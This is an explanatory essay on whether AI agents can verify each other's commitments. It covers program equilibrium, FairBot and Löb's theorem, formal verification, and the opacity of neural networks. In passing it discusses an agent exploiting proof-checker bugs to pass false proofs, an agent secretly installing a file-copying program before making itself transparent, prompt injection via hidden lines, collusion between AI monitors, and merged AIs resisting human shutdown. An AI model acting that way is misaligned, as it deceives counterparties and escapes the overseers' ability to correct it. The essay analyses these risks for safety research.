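# Can AI agents verify each other's commitments at realistic scale?

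## What it takes to verify another agent's commitment

An AI agent is a system that acts for itself or for an owner. Agents already send documents, make payments, book services and write software, and some now do these things with other agents. Such dealings depend on commitments, which are promises about future action that another party relies on. People make their promises credible with contracts, treaties and audits, as Levine notes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026). A program's owner can also give its code to the other side, which can then try to prove mathematically how the program will behave. Game theorists have shown that programs able to prove such things about each other can cooperate where they otherwise would not. It is much less clear whether that result helps the agents people use today, which combine ordinary software with very large neural networks.

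### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher tried it out in early 1950 by persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. In the one-shot version, players A and B each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

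| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Any payoffs ranked in the same order lead to the same result. Players who expect to meet again can sometimes avoid it, because defecting today may reduce what they get later. Two agents that meet only once to trade a service don't have that reason to cooperate.

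B's commitment gives A a reason to cooperate only if it is both verifiable and conditional. Without verification, B can promise to cooperate and then defect to take the 5. And if A were certain that B would cooperate whatever happened, A's best reply would be to defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) phrases the useful kind of commitment as "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate". Against a player bound in this way, A earns 3 by cooperating verifiably and at most 1 by doing anything else. When two programs can read each other and neither side gains by switching to a different program, game theorists call the pair a program equilibrium.

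A commitment has value only if the other party believes it, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes. Reading an agent's code gives little reason to believe its commitment when the reader can't inspect all of the code or the owner can change it afterwards. Credible commitments also have uses that people outside the bargain would not welcome. According to Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, credibility makes threats more effective as well as agreements, and Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation mainly as a model of collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check on each other.

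### One file, one job

Suppose agent A holds a confidential file, such as a company's customer list, and agent B offers to do a job with it. B promises to use the file only for that job and then delete it. If A doesn't send the file, the job doesn't get done and each agent gets 1. If A sends it and B keeps the promise, each gets 3. If B keeps a copy and sells it, B gets 5 and A gets 0. A moves first here, unlike in the table, but the problem is the same. Once B has the file, B does better by selling a copy, and A can foresee this, so A never sends the file. A commitment from B alone would be enough to solve the problem, because it only applies after A has cooperated.

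Writing the promise into B's instructions doesn't settle the matter. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the reasons: an agent can make mistakes, text that it reads along the way can redirect it, and it may serve somebody else's interests. Between people the law helps, because a breach has a price. But the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person that must answer for a breach, and although the company behind B may be liable, compensation won't make a leaked customer list confidential again. A would like to know beforehand. For that, A has to establish four things:

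1. The promise can be stated exactly.
2. B's program satisfies the statement.
3. That program is the one B is running.
4. This stays true after B is updated.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. B might show A a flawless program but run a different one, or run the right program only until the next update.

### The parts of an agent

What A would have to examine depends on what B consists of. *Harness Engineering* (2026), by Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, which studied the source code of eleven programming agents, sums up an agent as "a model plus a harness". The model is usually a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set by training. The largest models have trillions of them. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and they contain no line that A could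 read to find out what the model will do with a customer list. A system whose behaviour comes mainly from trained weights is called a learned system.

The harness is the ordinary code around the model. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats a common definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and the harness runs that loop. It assembles a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far, and sends this to the model. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. If the user's permissions allow it, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Harnesses vary widely in size. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, had all the essential parts in roughly 100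 lines of Python, while OpenAI's Codex had about 1.1 million lines of Rust.

This division causes two problems for A. A could read the command that deletes the file, because it is in the harness, but a typical agent runs that command only if the model's output calls for it. The model also usually runs on a provider's server while the harness runs somewhere else, so when B works on the file, it will probably send the contents to a machine it doesn't control.

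### Stating the promise

The word "delete" is ambiguous. B could remove the file from its working folder and still leave it in a backup, in a log, on the provider's server, or in the notes that some harnesses let a model store between runs. "For one job only" is even less clear, because it leaves open whether B may remember, for example, that A has four thousand customers in Spain.

A specification is the exact statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do or never do. Some promises are easy to write this way. Ciliberto and colleagues work through a contract in which a travel agency's agent needs a family's passport to obtain a visa. One clause requires every party that has received the passport to belong to the set of approved recipients, whose only member is the consulate. The clause works because every tool that can send the passport records the recipient, and the passport's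 contents never reach the agent. A can't use the same approach directly if B's model has to read the customer list to do its job.

A specification can be precise and still be wrong. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to read machine-checked results, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's two-line formal version looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless in one respect, because no one could prove the false statement. A is at more risk if the formal promise is weaker than the one A had in mind, because B's program could then satisfy it without doing what A wanted. For example, if the formal promise leaves out backups, B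 can give a correct proof and still keep the file.

### Testing and proof

Once A has a specification, it might start by sending B a hundred dummy files as a test and searching B's storage after each job. This would show what B did with those files, but a program that keeps copies only of files above a certain size, or only in March, could pass every time.

Formal verification means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The usual method is to model the program as a series of states, then prove that the required property holds at the start and that no possible step can break it. The property therefore holds after any number of steps, including in runs that nobody has tried. There is evidence that this helps in practice. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which researchers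 ran an automatic testing tool on three compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. They found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used, and none in the verified parts of CompCert, which has a formal proof of correctness.

Proofs of this kind are far too long and detailed for people to check by eye, so people use proof assistants, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

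Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking it is comparatively easy. Similarly, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a few seconds to confirm that 83 times 97 works. Someone looking for a proof has to choose, at every point, among an unlimited number of possible next steps, most of which lead nowhere. The checker only has to confirm that each step it is given follows from what came before by a fixed rule.

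In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checking program accepted the exported proof after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 parallel threads, and another after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80. A stranger with similar hardware could therefore check the proof in under half an hour, even though it took 167 years to find.

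This suggests that B, who wants the business, should supply the proof along with the program, and A should run the checker. A doesn't need to trust B, or whatever AI system wrote the proof, because the checker should reject a faulty proof. How hard it is for B to produce a proof for a program of realistic size is a separate question.

### The trusted base

Every proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Ringer and colleagues include formal models of parts of the system, such as the processor; parts that have no formal model, perhaps the operating system; and the tools that check the proof. The theorem statement belongs there too. Suppose the proof about B relies on a model of the disk in which deleting a file erases its contents. Many real disks only mark the space as free. If B uses one of these, the proof would still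 be valid, but anyone with recovery software could read the customer list.

The proof checker can also have bugs. Lean checks proofs in a small component, the kernel, and for years people found very few serious bugs in it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how that changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs and some users began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one to pass off a false proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Lean's developers still encouraged people to write independent checkers, of which there were 36 at the time of writing, and Breitner built one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

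That checker was among those used on the Riemann proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified four points within about a day: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and the proof is valid. They had a considerable advantage over A because the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a couple of lines using definitions from a shared library that experts had already vetted, while no such library has an agreed definition of "uses the file for one job only".

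### The running program and its updates

Unlike a theorem, a program on somebody else's computer may also change after it has been checked. The classical game theory assumes that each player receives the other's exact program. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption and point out that in practice a party may be able to query a model without seeing its weights, or may know only that two agents come from the same company. Part of the remedy may be attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it is running. The attestation would have to cover the harness on B's machine and, if the promise depends on the model, the weights on the provider's machine.

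Verification also has to keep up with software updates. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) followed five open-source harnesses, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They also ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks with the same model. Later releases did not solve statistically significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. The agent's behavior therefore changed even though the model's weights did not. In one session they describe, an update took effect without any action by the user. At 18 releases a week, a proof about the version A examined in the morning may not apply to the version running that evening.

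### Four positions

People disagree about what A should do. The most ambitious view, which Levine presents to mathematicians as a proof of concept, is that agents can read each other's programs, prove what the other will do, and cooperate on that basis. Leskelä doubts that this fits systems built by present methods, which may remain as opaque to one another as human brains are. Ciliberto and colleagues would leave B's model unexamined and rely on an enforcement program, a small piece of ordinary software that controls the money, data or access at stake and carries out the agreement whatever B tries to do. Another view is that A can accept evidence weaker than proof, such as B's track record, its test results, or assurances from others who know its internals better.

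## The case that agents can cooperate by proving things about each other's programs

The theorems behind this view concern a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's full source code as input and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The game is still played only once, with the same payoffs. But a player who replaces a cooperative program with one that defects may also change the other program's move, because the other program receives the new code as input.

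In the file job, A can wait for a proof about B before sending anything. The problem is harder when both sides set conditions. Suppose A and B want to swap confidential files at the same moment, and each will send its file only if the other does.

### Programs that cooperate only with copies

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium in 2004 with a very simple program. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two match exactly, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and credit Howard and McAfee with earlier versions. In Python it would look roughly like this, with `MY_SOURCE` standing for the program's own complete text:

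```
def play(opponent):
    if opponent == MY_SOURCE:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If both owners submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If A's owner submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

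Now suppose B's owner had submitted this instead:

```
def play(other):
    # cooperate only with copies
    if other == MY_SOURCE:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The programs have the same logic but different texts, so both defect and each side gets 1. Either the new variable name or the comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, would have been enough to cause this. Critch (2016) calls equality between programs a fragile condition for this reason. One of the harnesses mentioned earlier averaged 18 releases a week, and two copies of it would stop cooperating every time one updated before the other. An owner could add a list of other approved texts, but a person would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

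It would be better to judge B's program by what it does. A's program could run B's to find out, but if B's program begins by running A's, neither finishes. A's program could instead prove something about B's.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues have it look for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because both are texts, and any text can be encoded as a number. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too. FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, because no such proof exists.

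The outcome is much harder to predict when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates, which depends on whether the other has found a proof that the first one cooperates, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

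In fact both FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show this, using a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the sentence "PA has a proof of P", which is itself a sentence that PA can express, and read the arrow as "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove □P → P only if it can also prove P. This is surprising, because □P → P just means that P is true if PA can prove it. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, so PA can prove this claim only if it also proves 0 = 1. As Levine notes, this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

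To apply the theorem, let X be "A's FairBot cooperates with B's" and let Y be "B's FairBot cooperates with A's". The argument in Barasz and colleagues then goes as follows:

1. □X → Y. If there is a proof that A's FairBot cooperates, B's FairBot will find it and cooperate. PA can establish this from the code of B's FairBot.
2. □Y → X, for the same reason with the roles reversed.
3. So if □X and □Y both hold, X and Y both hold.
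4. □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y), because a proof of "X and Y" yields a proof of each half.
5. □(X and Y) → (X and Y), from steps 3 and 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "X and Y".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. There is no infinite regress, because the proof doesn't involve tracing one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning. It uses only the fact that a proof of cooperation would be enough to cause cooperation.

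The proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if PA has a proof of S, then P". In the FairBot case, P is "both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose PA has a proof of S. Then it has a proof of "□S → P", since that is equivalent to S. It also has a proof of □S, because PA can confirm that a given proof is valid. Together these give a proof of P. So □S → □P.
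2. The theorem assumes that PA proves □P → P. Combined with step 1, this gives □S → P.
3. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so PA has now proved S.
4. Since PA has a proof of S, it can prove □S, and by step 2 it proves P.

The programs matter only for establishing □P → P, so A's FairBot and B's FairBot can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, if those systems have enough in common. Barasz and colleagues give an example in which the two systems contradict each other and the programs still cooperate.

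There is now a shorter proof of cooperation for programs that use a slightly different test. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains James Payor's result that if PA proves □(□P → P) → P, then PA proves P. Let P be "everyone in the group cooperates". The post interprets □P → P as "the group is trustworthy", in the sense that it will cooperate if there is a proof that it will. Suppose that every member cooperates upon finding a proof that the group is trustworthy. If P is provable, then □P → P is provable too, because it follows trivially from P, and so everyone cooperates. The group is therefore trustworthy. PA can prove this, so everyone cooperates. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, this approach reduces the length and complexity of the proofs by roughly a factor of three.

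### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets a payoff of 3 when defecting would have earned it 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw because many things in the world would count as CooperateBots under a loose enough description. Their example is a cold virus, which "cooperates" by staying mild when it could mutate into a form that puts its host in hospital and has a small chance of causing a wider outbreak. Nobody feels obliged to reciprocate by infecting friends with it.

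PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and also that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot, while FairBot passes both. With the payoffs used here, the program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
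| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No program in the table does better than PrudentBot against any of the four opponents, but PrudentBot requires a more demanding proof. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it has to prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. This requires knowing that PA doesn't prove falsehoods of this kind, which PA can't establish about itself. So PrudentBot does this part of its search in a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. If it used plain PA for both parts, it couldn't cooperate with itself.

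PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, and "best" is hard to define here. Barasz and colleagues study a family of programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behavior. For any two members of the family that behave differently, a third cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot because of the same caution that makes PrudentBot successful. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no theorem that rules it out.

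### Putting a limit on the search

FairBot as described so far searches forever and never makes a move if there is no proof to find, so a usable version has to stop at some point. Critch and colleagues call theirs DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It checks proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. The limit can be too low, since a program limited to ten-character proofs can't prove even that DefectBot defects, but a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample for that.

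Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to such limited searches. Let P(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate". Suppose the proof system can show that, for all k above some value, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f(k) also exceeds some fixed multiple of the logarithm of k once k is large, then P(k) is provable for all k above some threshold. For DUPOC, f(k) is k, which meets this condition, so two copies cooperate when k is large enough.

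The logarithm appears because the number of digits needed to write k grows with log k. DUPOC with a limit of a billion has 1,000,000,000 in its code, and any statement about it must include that number. Raising the limit to ten billion adds one digit to the statement but allows the proof to be ten times as long. Because the limit grows so much faster than the statement, the proof fits once k is large enough.

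Nobody has worked out when that happens. Duclaux and colleagues checked the bounded theory in Lean, and their proof establishes that a threshold exists without giving its value. Löb's argument includes a step in which PA confirms its own proofs. Critch and colleagues assumed that if a statement has a proof of n symbols, the shortest proof that it has one grows in proportion to n. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a proven upper limit that grows like n to the 16th power, so doubling n raises the limit about 65,000-fold. This is good enough for the theorem, because the argument only applies the step to proofs that are very short compared with k, but it gives no reason to expect a low threshold. The step took up 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their formalization, most of which AI agents wrote. Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem, and remarks that with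 an explicit polynomial bound, Löb's argument would show how much computation is enough for cooperation, not only that cooperation is possible.

Search time is a separate difficulty from length. The programs in Critch and colleagues try every string of characters in alphabetical order, and the number of strings grows exponentially with the limit. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they prove what the programs would do rather than running them. Critch and colleagues reply that the search order doesn't affect the result. If the first string that both programs try is the right proof, both finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such programs could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary retail computer if they used a sensible search method. An owner who wants a deal could help by supplying the proof, as B did earlier. But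 this speeds up only the cases that end in cooperation, because a program must still try every string up to its limit before it defects for lack of a proof.

A similar result holds for programs that aren't perfectly predictable. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. If the limit on the proof search is high enough and q is at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least 90% when q is 0.95.

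None of these theorems guarantees that owners will choose cooperative programs. If both submit DefectBot, neither gains by switching, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated mixes of eight programs, including DUPOC, CooperateBot and DefectBot, in which more successful programs became more common over time. Every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. This is encouraging, although all eight programs are a few lines long and each could read the others completely.

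### Results that run against intuition

CUPOD(k), "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", reverses DUPOC(k)'s default by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although CUPOD never exploits anyone, Critch and colleagues proved that two CUPODs defect against each other for large k. A proof that both defect would cause both to defect, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists. The researchers suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions that cooperate mainly because they know little about each other. If those institutions became transparent to each other, a prediction of defection could be self-fulfilling. The researchers advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to adopt DUPOC-like policies first.

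Another program, CIMCIC, looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, even though they seem likely to end up each waiting for the other. CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other.

The outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD remained open until 2026. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. The natural argument is that the two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so they must make opposite moves, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument, because the two words aren't swapped inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by constructing a proof system in which swapping the two words turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. In that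 system, the conjecture holds for every limit k.

They also found a mistake by Critch and colleagues about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise marked "easy", Critch and colleagues asked what happens when DIMCID meets CooperateBot, and answered that both cooperate. In fact, for large enough k, DIMCID defects against every program. In logic, an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. So if DIMCID defects, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does, and that is the statement DIMCID has to prove in order to defect. Specialists missed this in a program of about five lines, which is a reason to have a computer check such claims.

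Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot with a limited search, as Critch and colleagues had asked, but they don't know whether it cooperates with itself or with DUPOC. Before cooperating, PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This means proving that a search of up to k characters fails, and the proof must itself fit into k characters. Whether it fits depends on how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency have to be, which is an unsolved problem. The version with unlimited search could use stronger axioms, but the limited version can only be given a larger search budget. If the proof doesn't fit, two PrudentBots defect against each other, and PrudentBot loses its advantage in the table above.

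### From small programs to AI agents

Critch and colleagues think that results of this kind may apply to more than programs that write formal proofs. They say the bounded theorem requires a reasoner that can represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they require. They regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, since any reasoner without them would become more powerful by acquiring them. The argument is plausible, but the FairBot derivation also requires that the program will certainly cooperate once it has the proof, which an agent could fail to do even if it were very good at logic.

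In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) makes a much broader prediction, that AI systems will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. Suppose A and B each have a utility function, which is a formula that scores possible outcomes by how much the agent values them. They could agree on a weighted combination of the two, build a successor that pursues it, and hand over everything they control, which would leave neither of them with a promise to break.

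Dai had described the mechanism in 2009. A and B build a joint machine in a way that lets both know what it runs, which is itself a demanding requirement. They program it so that if only one of them hands over its resources, it acts exactly as that agent would have acted, and neither loses anything by going first. This would enforce an agreement without a court or any other trusted third party. Dai conjectured that merging in this way makes possible the same agreements as reading each other's source code, but acknowledged that A and B would still have to bargain over the terms.

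Dai expects AI systems to be good at this partly because designers can explore a far larger range of possible minds than evolution did, and will have a competitive motive to look for ones that coordinate well. Dai also believes that people find coordination hard mostly because their values differ, and a merger would remove those differences. Others have added that software can expose its code and an exact memory, while people have to rely on stories and faulty recollection. Critics answered that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that an AI system could choose which code to show. These objections don't refute the forecast, which is about minds that someone might build. But today's language models have no written utility functions that two of them could combine.

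If Dai is right, this affects people too. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live securely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai objects that machines able to merge would not need those laws. Dai also sees a conflict with the common safety goal of letting humans shut an AI system down or change how it works. A system that allows this probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't, and might lose out in competition as a result.

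### What the theorems assume

The theorems about FairBot and its relatives are correct, and a computer has checked the bounded versions. Whether they apply to a given pair of agents depends on four assumptions:

- Each program receives the complete source code of the other. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection.
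- The code has an exact description in logic, so that a proof about the description is a proof about what the program does.
- It is common knowledge that the programs shown are the ones that run. Barasz and colleagues name perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their setup.
- There is a proof short enough to find, or at least to check, in the time available.

FairBot satisfies the last assumption because its designers wrote it so that others could reason about it. Only steps 1 and 2 of the six-step derivation state facts about the programs, and PA can prove both from a single if-statement: if there is a proof, cooperate. The other steps are pure logic and would be the same for any pair of programs. If the if-statement sat inside a harness with a million lines of code, the proof would also have to show that no other line could change the move or stop the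 program before it reached the if-statement. If a language model chose the move, step 1 would become a claim about what the model outputs whenever its input contains a valid proof, and PA could not prove that claim from an if-statement.

Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC rewards only cooperation it can verify, so an opponent made of "spaghetti code", too tangled to analyze, gets no reward. If B's agent were this tangled, DUPOC would defect against it even if B's agent was going to cooperate.

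## The case that learned systems are too opaque to verify

DUPOC would not cooperate with most of today's agents, because their important choices come from a neural network. Leskelä traces the idea of AI systems reading each other's source code to early discussions of AI safety, which often assumed that advanced AI would be built from a theory of how intelligence works. Such a system might have a compact design that another system could understand. But most progress has come from training systems in larger and more complex environments. If that continues, AI systems could become far more capable than people and still be as opaque to each other as human brains are.

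AI agents might be worse than people at judging whom to trust. Humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted to social life, while two AI systems with different training may have nothing comparable.

### Brains and weights

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Leskelä points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the connections between them, but most of the worm's workings remain obscure after years of work on simulating it. Paulson, in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, similarly likens AI systems reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans.

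The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because an MRI scan shows a brain only coarsely, whereas B's weights, if A can get them, are exact and complete. A could copy the model and run it as often as it liked, which nobody can do with a person. Paulson replies that this would require a sandbox, an isolated environment where the copy can do no harm, and that AI systems will find sandboxes hard to build for the same reasons people do. Running the copy would also be only a form of testing.

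Marcellino asks whether proofs about a neural network are computationally tractable. A could prove what the network outputs for any single input by carrying out its fixed series of arithmetic operations, but B's promise has to hold for every input. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 possible texts of just 1,000 fragments, and A would need an argument that covers them all at once. Trained weights contain nothing like the if-statement that made such an argument possible for FairBot.

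In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds has worked on this kind of problem for years as a maintainer of a software-testing tool with about a million users, and supports formal verification as one method among several.

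Two prominent defenders of formal verification for AI mostly accept that learned systems are too opaque to verify. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees that this is true of a model's weights. Steve Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, notes that researchers can prove bounds on the behavior of simpler networks, but doubts that this will be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Both would check what a model proposes to do rather than try to prove anything about the model itself.

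Omohundro also claims more generally that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof, and cites Gödel's completeness theorem. But the theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms, and some true statements about programs are not. Suppose B sells the customer list only if it finds a proof in Peano Arithmetic that 0 = 1. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, B never sells the list, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A real computer has limited memory, so for any fixed running time a proof does exist, because it could list every possible run, but it might be far too long for anyone to store.

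### Explaining a decision and verifying one

Interpretability researchers try to work out why a network produces its outputs. Some analyze a finished model, while others try to design models that are easier to understand from the start. One argument for the second approach, discussed by Leskelä, is that many different models may fit the same data about equally well, so some are likely to be understandable. The argument may not hold for general intelligence, especially when developers are competing and computing power is expensive.

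Another option is to divide an agent into modules that others can examine one at a time. Leskelä doubts that the parts of a capable agent's reasoning would be separate enough for this to work. An agent could also misuse a module that is trustworthy on its own, much as a dishonest firm can employ an honest accountant.

Even good interpretability tools might not tell A whether B will keep its commitment. Leskelä distinguishes between interpreting an agent's decisions and being able to simulate or verify them in a particular bargain, and thinks the gap is widest when one side is more capable or the two are adversaries. Suppose A's tools show that B's model deleted its last hundred files because it gave great weight to its clients' instructions. That would explain those deletions, but A still wouldn't know what B will do when a competitor offers ten times the usual price, or when a line hidden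 in the customer list tells B to keep a copy.

### Agents that redesign themselves

Opacity may be temporary. Leskelä suggests that very capable systems could understand intelligence better than human researchers do and rebuild themselves with simpler designs. They would have a reason to do so if transparency brought them more trade. Early systems would then be poor at making commitments despite their other abilities, while their successors would be good at it. A short reply to Marcellino offers a similar guess, that superintelligent systems may no longer be neural networks.

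Dai, who expects AI systems to merge, replied to Paulson that systems that improve themselves will probably end up with an explicit statement of their values, because this protects them against manipulation and gradual drift and makes coordination easier. Dai added that systems without such a statement could still negotiate a compromise and jointly build a successor that pursues it. The nearest human equivalent Dai can think of is having and raising children together, which is slower and much less reliable.

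With the second answer, the successor is also hard to verify. If A and B train it together as a neural network, each can watch the training, but neither can prove what the finished network will do. Another participant in the same discussion suggested a program that runs both original networks to score a situation and adds the scores. A could easily verify the addition, but not which scores B's network would give.

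There is some evidence that AI can rewrite software in a form that others can verify. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. But zlib was already ordinary code. To do the same for B, an AI would have to turn billions of weights into readable code without losing the abilities that made B worth hiring.

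Leskelä also sees a weakness in self-redesign that better engineering wouldn't remove. An agent could secretly change something in its environment before becoming transparent. For example, B might install a program on another server to copy every file passing through, then rebuild itself to be transparent. A could read every line of the new B and find nothing wrong.

### Proofs about symbols and promises about the world

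Even if A could read B's program and B had hidden nothing, A would still have to ask how much a proof about that program establishes. This question has arisen mainly over two proposals for making AI safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want AI systems that provably meet requirements set by humans. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of methods that each combine three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both.

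Ammann counts Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay against both proposals as one of the two most substantial critiques. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical and social world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in its onboard software would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. Despite enormous investment, self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash either.

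Hatfield-Dodds makes a related criticism of the three-part design. Someone who offers a proof based on a world model still has to convince everyone else that the model matches the world, so the proof only shifts the problem to the model. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see people work directly on what could go wrong and why.

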